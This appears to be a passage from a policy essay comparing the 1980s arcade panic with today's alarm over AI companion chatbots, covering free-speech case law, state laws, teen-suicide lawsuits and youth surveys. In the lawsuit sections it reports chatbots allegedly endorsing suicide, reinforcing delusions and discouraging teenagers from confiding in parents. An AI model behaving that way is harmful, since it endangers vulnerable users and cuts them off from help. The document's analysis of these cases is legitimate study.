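Later in 1983 the same court, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, upheld a total ban in *Marshfield Family Skateland, Inc. v. Town of Marshfield*. Local merchants submitted a videotape of five games as evidence that the games were expressive. The judges still regarded them as advanced pinball machines, though they allowed that future games might contain enough expression to count as speech. The town said the machines drew crowds of young people to a beach resort that already needed extra police in summer. A summer-only ban would have addressed that, but the judges said a law could pass rational-basis review without being the best available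 solution. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the merchants' appeal, according to GamesIndustry.biz.

Judges disagreed about whether video games were speech. The Massachusetts court cited trial judges in Illinois and New York who had ruled in 1982 that they were. In October 1983, the Connecticut Superior Court (1983) cited two federal courts that had "categorically rejected" the idea that they were speech.

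The Fifth Circuit struck down Mesquite's age limit, which let children play if a parent came along, but the Massachusetts court upheld Marshfield's much stricter total ban. Marshfield had somewhat better evidence, but the main difference was how the judges applied the rational-basis test. The Fifth Circuit expected Mesquite to show a real connection between the age limit and truancy or crime, while the Massachusetts court would accept any reason a town might plausibly have had. A list of past panics that includes only Mesquite makes the courts of the 1980s look far more hostile to arcade restrictions than they were.

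### The 2011 ruling that games are speech

By 2001 judges had begun to treat video games as speech. That year a federal appeals court blocked an Indianapolis ordinance that limited minors' access to violent arcade games. California nevertheless passed a law in 2005 that banned selling or renting violent games to anyone under 18. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

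Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, said that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do. California's law restricted games because of their content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, and it failed for several reasons.

California admitted it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Most of the studies it relied on showed only a correlation, and the effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." The state's main expert had acknowledged finding the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California did not restrict. The law also applied to children whose parents had no objection to the games, and the industry's ratings already gave parents who did object most of the help they needed.

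Scalia also listed earlier scares over dime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books, television and song lyrics. He took much of the list from a brief by the Cato Institute, which now makes a similar comparison with chatbots. He used the history to argue that Americans had often complained about violent entertainment for children but had no long tradition of banning it, so California could not claim a traditional exception to the First Amendment. Selection bias matters less here because the legal argument does not depend on whether the old fears were correct.

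Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the law was invalid, but only because its wording was too imprecise. Alito warned judges not to assume that a new technology is "fundamentally the same" as one they already know. His warning also applies to anyone who draws conclusions about chatbots from the history of pinball.

If a chatbot's output is speech, this ruling would make it hard for a state to restrict what chatbots say to children. The state would have to show that the harm is real and the restriction is necessary, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice." The main exception is sexual material. A 1968 decision lets states keep minors from buying material that is obscene by standards appropriate to children, and states need only a rational belief that it harms them.

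### Age checks, social media and warning labels

The Supreme Court made age verification laws easier to defend in June 2025. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults. The checks burden adults, who have a right to see most of the material. But Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, regarded that burden as incidental to keeping the material from minors, who have no right to it. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more demanding strict scrutiny.

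This decision helps states that want to keep sexually explicit chatbots away from children. It offers much less support for the GUARD Act, which would require age checks for nearly every chatbot, because most of what a teenager reads on ChatGPT is not sexual. If that text counts as speech, the teenager probably has a right to read it.

In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio's social-media law, which requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account. Ohio's law resembles laws on AI companions more closely than the Texas law does, because it covers ordinary conversation and not just pornography. The Ohio law is hard to reconcile with Scalia's opinion in the video-game case, where he wrote that laws requiring prior parental consent for speech "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto." Other appeals courts could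 disagree with the Sixth Circuit, and the Supreme Court might then have to resolve the conflict.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, is also fighting laws that require mental health warnings on social media. It had a case under way in Minnesota by June 2026. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reports on a suit against California's law, and *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law* (Mion, 2026) reports on one against New York's.

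NetChoice argues that the state cannot force a company to express the state's opinions. Speaking for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) says the New York law would turn websites into the state's "mouthpieces." The Minnesota complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026), describes the effects of social media on mental health as a subject of "intense scholarly and social debate." A judge has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

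These suits are less of a threat to the notices that companion laws require. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, governments have had more freedom to make businesses disclose undisputed facts, such as the fact that a chatbot is not human. A label stating that AI companions damage teenagers' mental health would be much easier to challenge in court.

NetChoice sued over two other children's laws in November 2026. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that one of them, New York's SAFE for Kids Act, restricts personalized social-media feeds for minors. The other, Vermont's design code, is due to take effect at the start of 2027. It would make websites sort users by age and take care over how their design and use of data affect minors (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). NetChoice objects that the Vermont law doesn't define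 a "proportionate" age check and would push sites to collect sensitive information from everyone.

The Vermont case is probably the most useful one to watch for AI companions because the state's law, like California's SB 1119, makes companies responsible for how their design affects children. If Vermont's law fails because it regulates speech, companion companies can use much the same argument.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

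Nobody appears to have challenged a state companion law in court as of early December 2026. That is not very surprising, since few of the early laws are in effect and they require little of companies. New York's second law, which bars twelve features, is more likely to be challenged.

Anyone who wants to block that law before it takes effect on January 1 has little time left. The AI company xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people. It filed the suit on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue. xAI has appealed. Because the refusal rested mainly on the delay, it does not settle whether AI output is speech.

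The best-known ruling on that question comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought against the company behind Character.AI. The company asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. She reasoned that the company had to explain what made words assembled by a language model expressive, rather than just point out that chatbots resembled games and other protected media.

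Conway let most of the claims go forward, including product-defect claims based on the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Her decision resembles the Massachusetts ruling on Caswell's arcade. In both cases the judges said the company or owner had not yet shown that the product was speech, but left open the possibility that someone might show it later, as eventually happened with video games.

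Chatbots have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than Space Invaders had. They produce words, and a Character.AI conversation has the characters and dialogue that Scalia mentioned. Many users ask about politics, religion or health, and a law forbidding chatbots to discuss those subjects would look like censorship. The main counterargument is that no human chose the particular reply, and a company that cannot predict what its model will write has trouble claiming the reply as its own message. But this doesn't defeat the user's right to read the reply, and Conway accepted that the company could rely on that right.

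Higher courts will probably treat much of what chatbots write as protected speech, at least when a law restricts it because of its content. If they don't, states will usually need only a rational basis for their AI companion laws, and nearly all of those laws should survive.

### Which rules are safest

The table assumes that courts do treat chatbot output as speech. It runs roughly from the safest rules to the most exposed.

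| Rule | Likely test | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping sexually explicit material from minors | Rational basis for the restriction on minors, intermediate scrutiny for adults' age checks | Very good |
| Notices that the chatbot is not human | A lenient test for undisputed facts | Very good, unless the notices are so frequent that they disrupt conversation |
| Referring suicidal users to a crisis line | Probably lenient or intermediate | Good |
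| Limits on time, notifications and memory | Intermediate, if they apply regardless of what the chatbot writes | Fair |
| Risk assessments | Unclear | Doubtful if a company sues |
| New York's bars on opinions, flattery and claims to have feelings | Strict | Poor |
| A ban on companions for everyone under 18 | Strict | Poor |

Limits on time and notifications are more likely to survive in court than rules about a chatbot's opinions because they don't depend on what it says. Scalia pointed out that a legislature has more freedom to act on a prediction of harm under intermediate scrutiny, the test courts generally apply to content-neutral laws. A state could therefore defend a nightly time limit with evidence too weak to support a ban on flattery.

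The risk assessments in California's SB 1119 are more vulnerable in court than their broad political support suggests. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states blocked part of an earlier California law that made companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, because the judges thought it forced companies to give opinions about speech. SB 1119 might avoid that problem if its assessments stick to product tests, but opponents have an obvious argument to try. Although OpenAI supported the law, another company or NetChoice could still sue.

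New York's rule against a chatbot presenting opinions restricts speech because of its content, which was the majority's objection to California's video-game law. It is also hard to say exactly which replies count as opinions or flattery, and Alito objected to the California law's imprecise wording. New York would have a better chance of defending its rules against encouraging suicide or secrecy, because it can point to a specific danger.

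Scalia criticized California's law for letting a child have any violent game as long as a parent bought it, which he thought was a strange way to treat something supposedly dangerous. The GUARD Act's ban would avoid that criticism because it has no parental exception, but it would also reach children who use companions without trouble. Congress would have to show that nothing milder would work, while California and several other states were trying milder rules.

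Voluntary safeguards could also weaken the case for legislation on AI companions. Video-game ratings helped defeat California's law because they left the state little to do. If Character.AI and its competitors all kept minors out of open-ended chat, they could argue that a ban was unnecessary. For now, their safeguards differ too much for that argument to be strong.

Courts will probably cut back some of the restrictions on AI companions but leave a substantial part in place. They may also act sooner than they did with arcades, because NetChoice has the money to challenge laws in state after state before they take effect, whereas Caswell was a restaurant owner trying to open one arcade. Legislatures can also respond quickly. Mesquite's council changed its ordinance within a month of losing in court.

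Judges could also impose restrictions themselves. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If the court agreed, Florida teenagers would lose access to a general-purpose chatbot that all the state companion laws passed so far still allow them to use.

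## Case reports: from stolen lunch money to deaths

The stories behind the arcade alarm were mostly about children who stole small sums, skipped lunch or missed school, and few included a name or a date. The alarm over chatbots draws on accounts of young people who died, which are less likely to turn out false because they come with transcripts. It is much harder to establish whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths, and no jury appears to have decided that question as of early December 2026.

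### What stood behind the arcade stories

Many of the arcade stories appear in a memorandum that the Consumer Association of Penang sent to the Malaysian government in 1982, which Multinational Monitor quotes at length. Most games cost 40 cents and lasted a few minutes, and the association said its study had found children spending up to $10 in a few hours. Some went hungry at school to save money for the machines. A teacher told the association that a pupil had stolen $12 from his parents to play. Children bet against each other until one had lost everything. Two children were so absorbed in a game that they did not notice their baby brother had fallen down the stairs.

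The stories are plausible, but as quoted they have no names, dates or schools, so nobody could check them. The association was campaigning for a ban, which gave it a reason to pick the worst examples. "Up to $10" describes the biggest spenders and doesn't show what an ordinary player spent.

The memorandum also said that in the first half of 1979 the Hong Kong police took 1,656 people under 19 into custody for stealing money to play video games, about nine a day. Multinational Monitor reprinted the figure without citing a police report or any other source. Police can easily count arrests for theft, but to count thefts committed to pay for video games, they would have to ask each child what the money was for and believe the answer. The total may have covered juvenile thefts of many kinds. Even an accurate count would not show how many of these children would have stolen money for something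 else if there had been no arcades.

The American stories were not much better supported. The arcade owner in Burlington, Kentucky, disputed most of what a mother said her son had spent there, though each woman had a reason to favor her own account. The claim about drug dealing was the weakest, since even the city of Mesquite, which went to court over it, had no evidence.

Most of the arcade stories faded without anyone disproving them. A pupil in Penang probably did steal $12. But even if every story was true, the harms were small, and people could forget them once they had something else to worry about.

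Lawsuits that blamed a suicide on a song or a television show are a closer comparison. In 1985 the parents of John McCollum, who was 19, sued Ozzy Osbourne over the song "Suicide Solution." In 1990 Judas Priest faced a claim that it had hidden messages in its music. After a father sued Netflix in 2021 over *13 Reasons Why*, researchers concluded that watching it did not predict suicide among young people, according to Freethink. Everyone who played the Osbourne record heard the same words, so it was fair to ask why so many other listeners had come to no harm. That question is harder to ask about a chatbot, because each user gets different replies.

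### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Setzer talked to a character based on Daenerys, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The founders had just returned to Google in a deal that brought Character.AI $2.7 billion, Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

Two exchanges in the logs have drawn the most attention. In one, the character asked Setzer whether he was considering suicide, and he mentioned something that made him hesitate. News reports often quoted only the sentence of its reply that seems to dismiss his hesitation. Freethink quotes more of the reply, including "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" As a whole, the reply opposes suicide, though clumsily.

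The later exchange is more ambiguous. Setzer suggested he could come home to the character right away, and the reply urged him to. Some readers take "home" to mean death. According to Freethink, the model may just have been continuing a fantasy in which he joined the character in her fictional world.

That is a reasonable guess about how the model produced the reply, but it does little to settle Garcia's claim that the product was unsafe for a child. That claim depends more on how a distressed 14-year-old would understand the words than on any intent behind them.

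Freethink rejects most of the lawsuit's account but concedes that the chatbot failed to warn anyone, and that a lawyer could argue this was negligent. It also points out that many users act out emotional crises they are not having, so alerting someone every time would waste emergency workers' time. This is a good objection to automatic emergency calls, but a weaker one to stopping the role-play and showing a crisis number, which would interrupt a pretending user for only a few seconds.

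Garcia also alleged that the defendants knew the technology was dangerous, marketed it to children anyway and used their conversations to train it. Chat logs could not prove these allegations, so she would have needed company documents and witnesses. The company mainly argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which the judge was not ready to accept. The two sides then settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. No court decided whether the product was defective or contributed to Setzer's death.

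Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," and Dupré adds that the company had struggled to earn revenue. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so families with open claims may have to wait alongside its other creditors, and less of the evidence may come out at trial.

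### Adam Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their argument that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also say that ChatGPT failed to disengage from dangerous conversations and that OpenAI's interest in keeping users engaged conflicted with its safety procedures.

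Both sides rely on the chat logs. The family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations went on. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

Both counts could be right. If they are, the referrals did not work, and the main dispute is over what a safe product would have done after the tenth or fiftieth referral. That also raises doubts about the twelve new state laws, which all rely on crisis referrals, though Oregon's law at least covers what happens after the first one. According to Mondaq, the court in the Raine case has not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death.

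In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT, including the Raines'. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The request for coordination described eight of the cases, five of them over deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

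Only two of those five were minors, so the number of lawsuits overstates the evidence about children. An age limit would not have kept the other three away from ChatGPT.

Among the adults' logs, Zane Shamblin's is especially hard to explain away. Early one morning Shamblin, who was 23, indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. The reply reads as a farewell and praises him. It lacks the fantasy setting that made Setzer's conversation ambiguous. A single reply doesn't show what came earlier in the conversation or what else was happening in his life, but this one is very hard to defend as the output of a safe product.

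OpenAI has used a different defense where a user harmed other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company said it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known what a user planned if he had repeatedly typed that he was suicidal.

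### Mathias Habib

Families have continued to sue. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in October.

The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. They allege that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical discussions he had not asked for, and that he came to believe that life was suffering and that death would free him. If they are right about his history, OpenAI cannot argue, as it did with the Raines, that the trouble began before ChatGPT. But teenagers can hide distress from parents and police, so the lack of a known history does not prove that he was well beforehand.

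His father, Charbel Habib, has been reading the logs. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia," a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man.

The painting suggests that he kept thinking about the conversations. The word count shows what they were about, but plenty of teenagers read Greek philosophy without coming to harm. Because the full logs preserve the order of the messages, they should show whether ChatGPT raised the subject unprompted, but not what persuaded him or whether he would have reached the same view from books.

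The laws on AI companions also fit this case poorly. The family describes something closer to a philosophy teacher than a friend or partner. Bans on romance, flattery and claims to have feelings might have changed very little in these conversations, but a rule against promoting suicide could have applied.

The same lawyers sued on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Both are recovering and can testify about how the conversations affected them. Chat logs do not contain that evidence, and the families of the dead cannot supply it.

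### The eight states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), each state filed a separate lawsuit in its own courts, but the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages.

The states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and conversations that promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they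 had told the chatbot. The logs could confirm or refute that allegation.

OpenAI responds that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are relevant to how common a problem might be, but they don't rebut the individual cases, because an average that low could still include a small number of teenagers who spend hours a day on it.

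The lawsuits also cover more than harm to children. The states complain about bad tax advice and about autonomous AI agents that commit computer crimes. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Goode treats attaching other causes to an issue as a clue that a fear is exaggerated. The clue is weak here, because whether the complaints about teenagers are true doesn't depend on the other complaints.

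The states have an easier task than the families because consumer protection law lets them win by showing that OpenAI misled people about a dangerous product, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. New Mexico used this approach against Meta, and a jury imposed $375 million in penalties for false claims about children's safety. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. A similar verdict against OpenAI would be a serious defeat for the company but would add little to what anyone knows about why Adam Raine died.

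More governments are involved than these eight. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, British Columbia sued it in September over a school shooting, and 42 states led by New York are investigating the company. Seven of the eight October lawsuits came from Republican attorneys general, while Democratic governors signed the strictest chatbot laws, in California and New York. Because the alarm has this much support in both parties, an election loss by either one is less likely to end it.

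### What a log can and cannot prove

A Pac-Man machine kept no record of who was playing. If a boy said he had stolen money for the game, a teacher might repeat the story to a campaigner, who might put it in a memorandum, and by then nobody could check the original account. A chat log with an AI companion preserves the exact words on both sides, in order, so the company, the family and a judge can all read the same text.

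The record is still incomplete. Lawyers choose which passages to put in a complaint, and the widely quoted sentence from Setzer's log shows how much a short excerpt can mislead. The log also leaves out what happened at school, at home and in other apps, so it is much better evidence of what the product did than of what the user was going through.

Even a complete chat log could not show how common a harm is. Suppose that five million teenagers confide in a chatbot, and that without chatbots one in 20,000 would die by suicide each year. If chatbots had no effect, about 250 of them would die in a year. If chatbots caused 50 more deaths, there would be about 300, and it would be very hard to tell from the logs which 50 the chatbots had caused. If chatbots instead prevented 50, there would be about 200, and the families of the 50 who survived would have no reason to sue. In all three cases, many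 of the teenagers who died would leave behind heartbreaking conversations about how they felt.

A chatbot's reply can make one explanation more likely than another. For example, a chatbot that discourages a teenager from talking to a parent has plausibly removed a chance of rescue. But nobody can know what would have happened to that teenager without the chatbot, so researchers have to estimate how much difference it made by comparing large groups of users and nonusers.

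Some rules can be justified without that estimate. If a user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, it is worth requiring the chatbot to reply well even if it did nothing to cause them. A ban on AI companions for all minors needs much more evidence, because it makes sense only if the companions do more harm than good across millions of users.

### Which parts of the stories may fade

If the forecast is right, these stories should prove unfounded, as the one about *Child's Play 3* did once the police checked it. But in the best-documented chatbot cases, checks have confirmed that Setzer and Raine had the conversations. The dispute is over what those conversations meant and what they caused. This is stronger evidence against the forecast than anything in the text of the new laws.

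The claims about cause are less secure. People will probably always be able to read the final exchange in Setzer's log in two ways, and the theory that philosophy led Mathias Habib to his death may look weaker once OpenAI's lawyers have gone through all the messages. Settlements would leave many such questions open, and people would keep believing whichever account they already believed.

New cases could also become rarer because the product has changed. Tech Justice Law says the coordinated lawsuits concern the design of GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and in August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. If those safeguards work, the stories will fade from the news within a few years, and people could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had little basis.

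## Surveys of arcade players and of young chatbot users

Surveys can include users who came to no harm, so unlike case reports, they can give some idea of how common a harm is. In the 1980s, researchers who questioned arcade players mostly found ordinary children, although the best-known study had links to Atari. Surveys of young chatbot users are less reassuring. About a third use AI for company, and those who do tend to be lonelier, but nobody has yet shown whether the chatbots make them lonelier.

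### The arcade study presented in Louisville

When towns began passing arcade ordinances, they had almost no research to go on. Education Week (1982) reported in February that Robin Smith, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, had searched for finished or ongoing studies documenting the harms the ordinances alleged and found none. Smith also found no documented proof of addiction.

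On October 26, 1982, a panel in Louisville, Kentucky, discussed what the Kentucky Historical Society calls a two-year psychological study. David Brooks, a former school principal and a consultant on preventing juvenile crime, had led the study and found little connection between going to arcades and truancy, crime, or drug and alcohol abuse. Another panelist, Patrick Huels, the Chicago alderman who had wanted to keep minors away from pinball, was not persuaded. He said the trouble came from where the arcades were and whom they attracted, not from the games.

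The study was probably much shorter than two years. By April 1982, according to Heard, Brooks had spent 30 hours watching and interviewing children, clerks and customers in shops with video games. He found no evidence that the games promoted truancy, theft or drinking, though some children were spending their lunch money on them. He planned to spend the next six months studying more than 2,000 young people. The larger study would have ended in October, so the Louisville panel was probably discussing it or an early version of it.

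At a Harvard conference in May 1983, Brooks presented interviews with 973 players aged 10 to 18 in the Los Angeles area, a smaller sample than planned. According to Foreman's *Researchers Cite Merits of Youths’ Video Games* (1983), the players spent an average of eight hours a week on video games, 80% of them spent less than $5 a week, and 6% said that they or their friends stayed out of school to play. Brooks concluded that the public's worries were based "on fear and not on facts," according to the Michigan Daily's *Video arcades safe for teens, study says* (1983).

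The $5 and the eight hours are hard to reconcile. At a quarter a game, $5 buys 20 games, and each would have to last 24 minutes to fill eight hours, far longer than most players lasted. The eight hours may include playing at home or watching friends, or some players may have guessed badly. The truancy figure could be too high, because it counts friends as well as the players themselves, or too low, because a truant might not confess to a former school principal. Because Brooks interviewed only players, he could not show whether they skipped school more than other children did.

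Atari also had a financial interest in the findings. It published Brooks's preliminary report in 1982, and its research institute gave $40,000 toward the Harvard conference. Atari executives had suggested the conference, according to Rosenfeld's *Scholars Look at Games People Play*, and the institute had given out about $1 million in grants in a year and a half. Whether Atari paid for the 973 interviews is unclear. Time's *Researchers consider home and arcade games to be teaching tools* called the research up to then "nascent and often flimsy" and gave Brooks's interviews as a typical example.

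### Better studies of arcade players

The Canadian researcher Desmond Ellis used a stronger method in *Video Arcades, Youth, and Trouble* (1984). Ellis surveyed 258 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at two schools near Toronto, including some who did not go to arcades, about their own stealing, vandalism, aggression, truancy, smoking and drinking. The research also included observation in more than 40 arcades. In general, going to arcades was unrelated to how often a child misbehaved.

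The exception was a small group who were often in the arcades after 10 p.m. They misbehaved more than most of the others and said their parents had less control over them. Weak parental control could explain both the late nights and the misbehavior, so closing the arcades might have changed little. Ellis recommended keeping children under 16 out of arcades after 10 p.m., a far milder rule than Mesquite's.

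In 1983 Gibb, Bailey, Lambirth and Wilson tested 280 people on six personality scales, including hostility, social withdrawal, self-esteem and obsessiveness, and found no significant differences between heavy and light players. *Negative correlates of computer game play in adolescents* (Colwell and Payne, 2000) gives the 1983 study's correlations between hostility and weekly playing time as 0.06 for males and −0.10 for females, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one. But the participants were between 12 and 34 years old, so the results are weaker evidence about children than their frequent use in this argument suggests.

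In *The role of video game playing in adolescent life* (1984), Egli and Meyers surveyed 151 people aged 10 to 20 in arcades. About 10% seemed to play somewhat compulsively. Those who played more did not have more problems with school, money, sports or social skills.

Other results were less favorable to the arcades. In 1987 Lin and Lepper asked teachers to rate the aggression of 234 children aged 9 to 11. Boys who went to arcades more often got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in boys' ratings. Playing at home was not linked to higher ratings. If the games themselves made boys aggressive, boys who played more at home should also have been rated as more aggressive, so the difference probably had more to do with which boys went to arcades or what happened there.

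Mesquite could not demonstrate drug dealing, but a survey in New York City found it. Heard describes how undercover state employees watched 102 arcades and other businesses with at least four machines. They saw people selling or using drugs inside or directly in front of 66% of them, including heroin at 25%. The survey did not compare these businesses with similar ones without machines, and in some neighborhoods the figure for pizza shops might have been just as high. Douglas Lipton, who directed the research, said that well-lit arcades with adult supervision did not have the problem and that the games had nothing to do with it. These findings support Ronnie Lamm's initial worries about supervision in Brookhaven and suggest that Huels had a point.

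For most players, then, the claims about delinquency and ruined schoolwork were exaggerated. The studies were too small and local to rule out harm to a minority, and most came out after the towns had passed their ordinances.

### The "electronic friend"

Some researchers in the 1980s also asked whether children were using arcade games as a substitute for people. *Some Uses and Gratifications of Arcade Video Game Playing* (Selnow, 1984) surveyed 244 children aged 10 to 14 at a summer sports camp. Heavy players were especially likely to regard the games as a source of companionship, and they more often rated the games above human friends for excitement, fun and ease of interaction.

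This sounds much like what people now say about teenagers and chatbots, but arcades were also places where children met their friends, as Colwell and Payne point out. They cite a 1995 survey of 120 British pupils in which the boys who played computer games most were more likely to prefer the games to friends, but also saw their friends more often outside school. In their own survey of 204 London pupils, those who played more were not clearly more isolated, although the boys with the greatest exposure to games reported slightly fewer good friends in their class.

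One hint of trouble came from a 1984 study by Dominick, in which boys who spent more time at arcades had lower self-esteem. The link was strongest among boys who went alone. That matters for AI companions because people normally use them alone. The British boys show that a child can prefer a machine to people without losing friends, but they often played with those friends, unlike a teenager confiding in a chatbot at night.

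### How many young people use AI companions?

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as use. The 72% figure for American teenagers comes from a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 13- to 17-year-olds and includes anyone who had used a companion even once. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that, in the same survey, 52% used companions at least several times a month and 33% had used them for social interaction and relationships.

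Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in Britain had interacted with an AI companion, but only about half of those were regular users. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

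The largest of these surveys, Gallup's from November 2026, covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, though a Russian newspaper report, *Исследование* (Век, 2026), gives a more exact 15,925. Gallup found that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The sample includes both minors and adults, so the 33% is not an estimate of companion use among the people an age limit would affect.

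| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | UK, 18 to 24 | Ever interacted with an AI companion | About 80% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13 to 17 | Ever used one | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13 to 17 | Used one at least several times a month | 52% |
| Young Life, 2026 | 11 countries, adolescents and young adults | Say they have one | Over 33% |
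| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13 to 17 | Used one for social interaction and relationships | 33% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 16 countries, 15 to 22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

Age and country explain some of these differences, but wording can change the figure a lot even within one group. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. When they had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their favorite chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner." Of the 237 who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of those conversations were probably fiction that the user thought of as a game.

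Young people may also avoid the term "AI companion." Spark and Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* reports that researchers testing one survey found the term carried a stigma for many young people and that "AI character" worked better. A teenager might therefore deny having a companion but describe a character who comforts them every evening.

Press coverage can change a survey's wording again. Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* describes the 33% from Common Sense Media as teenagers who "have relationships or friendships" with chatbots. But that figure could include a teenager who once used a chatbot to practice asking someone on a date. The most useful number for judging a ban would be the share of minors who regularly rely on a chatbot for emotional support, which is probably well below 72%.

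### Why are companion users lonelier?

In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so these users were not generally friendless. Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

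Suppose, for example, that a survey of 1,000 teenagers finds that 300 use an AI companion and 700 do not, and that 120 of the users (40%) and 140 of the nonusers (20%) are lonely. At least three different histories could have produced these numbers.

| What happened | Users who were lonely before | Users who are lonely now | Effect of the chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely teenagers sought out chatbots | 120 | 120 | None |
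| Chatbots made teenagers lonely | 60 | 120 | 60 more lonely |
| Chatbots helped lonely teenagers | 150 | 120 | 30 fewer lonely |

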